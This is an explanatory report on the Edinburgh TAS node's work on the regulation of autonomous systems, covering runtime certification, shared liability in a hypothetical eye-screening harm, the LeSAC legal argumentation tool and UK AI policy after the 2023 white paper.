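Abeywickrama and colleagues found that existing standards did not accommodate systems that adapt in use. The standards assume that engineers can state all the requirements, build the system and test it before release. The roadmap calls for assurance that continues during operation, including "continuous certification at runtime", but does not explain how an authority would do this. Systems whose functions change over time were the main subject of the TAS Functionality Node at Bristol, not the Edinburgh node.

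The specification may have to change too. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a mobility device for a disabled child, who will need different help as their skills develop. Comparing the old and new specifications line by line would not be enough, because a small change in wording could alter how the whole system behaves.

The roadmap recommends that regulators combine formal and informal checks. For self-driving cars, it suggests shared libraries of traffic scenarios, more simulation and audits by independent organisations. It also warns that current procedures depend on people interpreting rules sensibly, so automation may expose gaps that nobody had noticed. Fairness is another problem because some definitions of it conflict, so no system can satisfy them all.

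More recent work has not closed these gaps. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, by Responsible AI UK and the European Trustworthy AI Association, draws on the TAS programme and an April 2025 workshop. It reports broad agreement on principles such as transparency and fairness, but an assessor still needs a test and a pass mark. In aviation, the FAA still treats assurance for continuously learning systems as a research question.

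### What happened to the planned cases?

The node had planned complete cases in drones, medical AI and social care, but there appear to be no published certification results from them. Design Informatics lists five papers from the project, on legal questions, risk and trust in medical AI, and none of their titles refers to a certification.

That list comes from one partner and is probably incomplete. Companies may also keep their dealings with regulators confidential, so the cases could have gone ahead without a public report.

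## Who is responsible for harm, and how can designers work with unsettled law?

Even a well-tested system will sometimes hurt someone. Many people build a medical AI system, and many more choose, install and operate it, so it may be unclear who is responsible when a patient is harmed. Li and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem. Participants in the node's 2022 workshops found it hard to say where one organisation's responsibilities ended and another's began.

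### One missed diagnosis

In the eye-screening example, a data supplier sells the developer photographs, some of which show early diabetic damage but are labelled "healthy". The developer trains the model on most of them and tests it on the rest. The test labels contain the same kind of mistake, so the model appears to work. A hospital buys it and, to save money, asks its eye doctor to look only at the photographs the model flags. The model fails to flag a patient's early damage, so the doctor never sees the photograph, and the patient later loses the sight of one eye.

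The supplier, the developer, the hospital and the doctor may each have a valid argument. The supplier can say that the developer should have checked the labels, and the developer can say that its instructions told the hospital to recheck a sample of cleared patients. The hospital relied on the regulator's approval, and the doctor could not review a photograph that nobody passed on.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation makes the manufacturer, here the developer, the main party responsible for compliance. Li and colleagues considered this a gap, because different organisations control different steps. The EU's AI Act spreads the duties more widely. *Legal Provocations for HCI in the Design and Development of Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022) is a legal analysis, without fieldwork, of what the 2021 draft of the Act would require of designers. (HCI is human-computer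 interaction.) Under the draft, the "provider" that puts a high-risk system on the market must test it, keep records and monitor it, while the hospital must report serious incidents and stop using the system if it has reason to think it dangerous.

Now suppose the hospital tested the model on its own patients before buying it, and this first version would have caught the damage. The developer later sends an update under its change plan, and the updated model misses the damage. The hospital's test covered only the old version. The hospital's share of the responsibility may depend on whether the developer explained the change, and whether the hospital could have refused the update or tested it first. The developer may have met every condition in the plan, since an update can detect more disease overall and still miss a patient whom the old version would have caught.

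The hospital's position changes if it makes the modification itself. Under both the draft and final Acts, an organisation takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, changes its intended purpose or puts it on the market under its own name. A hospital that started using the model to look for glaucoma could therefore become a provider, possibly without realising it. If the model kept learning from the hospital's photographs, the hospital would also be a data supplier.

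### Preventing harm, finding its cause and paying for it

Li and colleagues list several remedies, which serve different purposes. Clear duties for developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) serve mainly to prevent harm. If the contract had specified who must recheck cleared patients, somebody might have done it. They also suggest an independent check when a product passes from development to use. An assessor with a separate set of photographs could have exposed the labelling mistakes, but one who only read the developer's paperwork probably would not have.

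People using the system can prevent harm only if they can intervene. Urquhart and colleagues summarised the draft Act's approach to human oversight as "Action not explanation". The person overseeing a system must be able to disregard its output, override it or stop it. The eye doctor in the example might fully understand how the model works and still be unable to help a patient whose photograph never arrives.

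Traceable records help investigators find the cause of harm. A useful record would show which version examined the photograph, what result it gave, what the hospital's settings were and whether anyone looked at the image. Investigators could then run the old and new versions on the same photograph. But this comparison would not establish whether the developer had been careless, which depends on what a reasonable developer would have done. Records can also provide evidence against the organisation that keeps them, so a voluntary system may miss the cases that matter most.

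The patient still needs money for care and lost earnings. Workshop participants raised the possibility of group responsibility, such as holding a whole software team liable. This would avoid a search for the engineer who made the mistake, but it could be unfair to a team member who had warned the others. The team might also have less money than the company that employed it.

Insurance makes it more likely that a liable company can pay. In 2022 the MHRA proposed requiring manufacturers to cover their legal liability for adverse incidents, in proportion to the device's risk class and type and the company's size. Company size is an awkward measure because a small company's software can injure as many people as a large one's. With ordinary liability insurance, the patient must also still show that someone was liable. A compensation fund could pay without that proof, which makes it the better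 answer to the many hands problem when the evidence is unclear. But if every company paid the same into the fund, careful developers would subsidise careless ones.

A patient can receive a payment without learning what went wrong or whether the hospital will change anything. Making Systems Answer, a separate Edinburgh project that the philosopher Shannon Vallor helped lead, approached responsibility through answerability, which concerns what people and organisations owe to those affected by a harm, such as giving reasons, acknowledging the harm and putting things right. On a common philosophical view, people are responsible for a harm only if they had enough knowledge and control, and when many people are involved, perhaps nobody did. Under answerability, the hospital could still owe the patient an answer even if nobody there could have predicted the mistake.

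### A drunk passenger in a driverless car

Clear duties are hard to write when nobody knows how the law will apply to a new machine. A rule that the driver must not be drunk has at least three readings for a driverless car. If the car is the driver, it always complies, because it can't be drunk. If a person in the car has to be ready to take over, that person must stay sober, and the rule requires nothing of the manufacturer. On a third reading, the manufacturer must build the car to check that someone sober is on board.

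With support from the node's grant, Yiwei Lu, Zhe Yu and four colleagues, including Schafer, Ireland and Urquhart from the node, designed a legal support system called LeSAC to help engineers with such choices. They wanted it to act like a company's own lawyer, setting out the possible outcomes and the arguments for each, rather than like a judge who gives one answer. Their paper appears in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms into Formal Representations*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2023).

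LeSAC starts with an ontology, a structured vocabulary that defines categories such as "driver" and "intoxicated" and the rules connecting them. A separate list holds the facts of a case or a proposed design. Standard ontology software reports an error and stops when its rules and facts contradict each other, which is a serious limitation in law, where rules often conflict. Lu and colleagues therefore added formal argumentation, a method that treats each chain of reasoning as an argument, identifies which arguments conflict and works out which can be accepted.

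In the researchers' example, a driverless car hits someone, and its only passenger is drunk. The engineers are considering a design in which the car asks the passenger, sober or not, to get out and help. Existing law requires a driver to help an injured person. The researchers made up a second rule against letting a drunk passenger get out unaccompanied. They linked each rule to a broader legal principle.

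| | Argument for getting out | Argument for staying in |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The passenger counts as having caused the accident, and someone is injured | The passenger is drunk |
| Rule | Move the injured person to a safe place | A drunk passenger must not leave the car |
| Principle | Protecting human life comes first | AI products should not put their users at extra risk |

If the engineers rank the protection of life above the user's safety, the first argument defeats the second and LeSAC derives the conclusion that the passenger should get out. Reversing the ranking produces the opposite conclusion. Yu and Lu (2022) worked through both cases in full in *An Argumentation-Based Legal Reasoning Approach for DL-Ontology*, where DL stands for description logic, the formal language of the ontology. The facts and rules produced 22 arguments. Under either ranking, the passenger lost their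 driving licence and faced criminal responsibility, so the ranking affected only the conclusions about getting out and helping.

An engineer can use the method to check a whole design for conflicts, or to see the effects of changing one feature. The software also lists the facts, rules and ranking behind each conclusion, and this list could go into the records that regulators increasingly expect.

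Much of the legal work happens before the software runs, when someone has to choose the relevant laws, translate them into logic, attach a principle to each and rank the principles. Lu and colleagues noted that a principle protecting life outranks one protecting money in many contexts but not all, so a lawyer might need a different ranking for another case. The example treats the answer to the most contested question, whether the passenger is the driver, as a fact, so someone would have to write another version to explore a different reading of "driver".

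The facts also need checking. The example lists as facts both that the injured person has died and that this person needs emergency aid. LeSAC does not report a conflict, because none of its rules connects the two. A human reader would probably notice the contradiction at once, but might miss it in a list of several hundred facts.

Lu and colleagues encoded this one case to show that the system was feasible. They did not report a trial with engineers or compare the system's answers with those of practising lawyers. They planned to fit it into an ordinary engineering workflow. A trial there could test whether it saves time or gives engineers too much confidence in a simplified version of the law.

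### Risks that people find at work

Software like LeSAC can reason only about facts that someone has entered, and the people who approve a system may not know the important ones. A cyber-security expert described interviews with the safety engineers who had to sign off a car's braking system. The system had roughly 20 sensors that all used machine learning, but the engineers said there was none on the vehicle.

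The expert was one of five people Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024) spoke to for *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*. The others were three employees of a medical device company and a policy expert who had worked for the MHRA. The researchers held five online discussions of about an hour each, with no prepared questions, only an interest in risk. They then analysed the transcripts for how each person recognised and dealt with risk.

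An "epistopic" is a topic people have to deal with to know something, such as measuring, testing or deciding what counts as evidence. Crabtree and colleagues took the word from the sociologist Mike Lynch, who showed that scientists in different fields do these things differently. "Iterable" means that researchers can study the same topic in another workplace and add to what they know. The "iterable epistopics" of risk are the dangers people discover while working and the methods they use to handle them.

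One such danger comes from how a customer organises its staff. The device company's research director said that in Scotland a few people ran one tightly controlled disease screening service, while in England images passed through a series of increasingly expensive staff. Customers in England put the automation at two different points in this process, and the overall system detected disease at a different rate in each arrangement.

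The company had also built software that either classified an image or flagged it as uncertain. It could refer about one image in ten to a person and classify the rest correctly. Some customers disliked checking so many, but more automation might mean that one image in 100 was misclassified. In effect, the customer helps to choose the error rate, which makes it harder to hold the developer solely responsible for an error.

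*Responsibility and Regulation* (McGarry, Crabtree and colleagues, 2024) reports four hour-long interviews about medical devices, two with a regulator's software specialist and two with a company's development team. Several of its quotations also appear in the first paper, so it seems to draw on the same conversations, without the cyber-security expert. It adds detail about medical regulation but does not independently confirm the first paper.

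The regulator's specialist advised companies to define a device's purpose narrowly, because collecting enough evidence for a product that monitored "all aspects of diabetes" might take 20 years. Even then, deciding how accurate a new device must be may be hard if there is no earlier one to compare it with. A data scientist pointed out that a missed case of a slowly developing disease may be caught at the next annual visit, while false alarms send healthy people to specialists. Missed cases would matter more for a disease that kills within months.

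McGarry and colleagues concluded that accuracy alone might not be an adequate measure of trustworthiness. They also cited Helen Smith and Fotheringham's argument that software developers and clinicians should share responsibility for harm, because clinicians need to oversee the software's recommendations.

### Classifying risk in advance

Medical device law sorts products into risk classes before they go on sale. A tongue depressor is in the lowest class and a pacemaker in the highest. This lets a company estimate the cost of approval before it spends years on development, and it gives similar products similar treatment. It also gives a regulator something definite to enforce. If companies assessed their own risks without fixed rules, those with a strong commercial interest in finding few risks might underestimate them.

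The practitioners' accounts show that a new kind of AI can be hard to classify, because classification relies on earlier products and there may be none. The regulator's specialist said that the classification rules barely covered automation, beyond the difference between informing treatment and driving it. A company might bring respected experts to the regulator to argue for a minimum level of accuracy. This is a sensible way to deal with a new product, but it needs an independent check because the company chooses the experts.

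External assessors may not check systems very deeply. The research director said that assessors could in principle ask for the source code but lacked the expertise to examine it, so they looked at whether the company had followed proper processes. Urquhart and colleagues had already warned that a company could meet the draft AI Act's design requirements and still produce a system that violated fundamental rights.

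Crabtree and colleagues called general frameworks for managing risk "necessary but not sufficient", and their interviews support this. But they went too far in saying that, to the best of their knowledge, such frameworks included none of the risks they had found. Urquhart and colleagues themselves reported that the draft AI Act required designers to document how a system interacts with outside hardware and software, and to consider the environment in which people would use it. Even when a law covers a risk, people may still have to find out what that risk looks like in a particular clinic.

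Five hours of conversation can show that a risk exists, but not how common it is. Crabtree and colleagues argued that their findings apply more widely because the findings concern how work is organised, not just personal opinion. That is plausible for problems such as software updates, which every manufacturer must handle. But the participants were research partners willing to talk, and the device company had to approve reports of its discussions before the researchers could use them. Many other partners refused to go on the record, so some of the worst problems may be missing.

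### The 2023 white paper and UK policy since

In March 2023, a UK government white paper set out five principles for AI, including safety, fairness and accountability. Existing regulators would interpret them for their own sectors, without new legislation at first. Li and colleagues thought the plan lacked detail about institutions. They warned that the plan could leave companies less certain of their obligations without clear criteria for when regulators would intervene.

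*AI regulation* (Krook, Downer and colleagues, 2023) is the TAS Hub's response to the white paper. Four of its 14 authors, Ramamoorthy, Robin Williams, Stuart Anderson and Phoebe Li, belonged to the node, so the response includes their views but is not a statement by the node. Krook and colleagues said the principles would not allocate legal responsibility fairly through existing law. They saw "huge gaps" between the principles and practical rules about who is liable, and wanted organisations to decide who is responsible for outcomes before adopting a system.

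They recommended several remedies that Li and colleagues had discussed. For high-risk systems they added strict liability, under which an injured person does not have to prove fault. Their models for compensation included New Zealand's national scheme and the international fund for oil pollution.

Krook and colleagues also thought that the existing routes to redress put too much of the burden on individuals. A job applicant may not know that an algorithm rejected them, and may be unable to afford a lawyer. They recommended continuous monitoring, independent checks and a simple national system for reporting problems with AI, similar to the Yellow Card scheme for side effects of medicines. They were more cautious about a legal duty for regulators to consider the five principles. Such a duty would strengthen regulators' authority but might make it harder for them to adapt.

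General-purpose models make the many hands problem worse. One company may train a model on data from many sources, and another may adapt it for a hospital. Krook and colleagues wanted an explicit chain of responsibility showing which obligations pass from one organisation to the next. They feared that the government's light-touch approach would encourage companies to avoid responsibility to grow faster.

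The government kept its approach in February 2024 and did not introduce the legal duty at that stage. Parliament was more specific about cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for how an authorised self-driving vehicle behaves, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. This partly settles who counts as the driver, which Lu and colleagues had to assume.

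In medicine, the government's acceptance of the National Commission's recommendations did not by itself change the law on compensation. Until that law changes, the patient in the eye-screening example would probably have to bring a claim and show either which of the many parties involved was negligent or that the product was defective.
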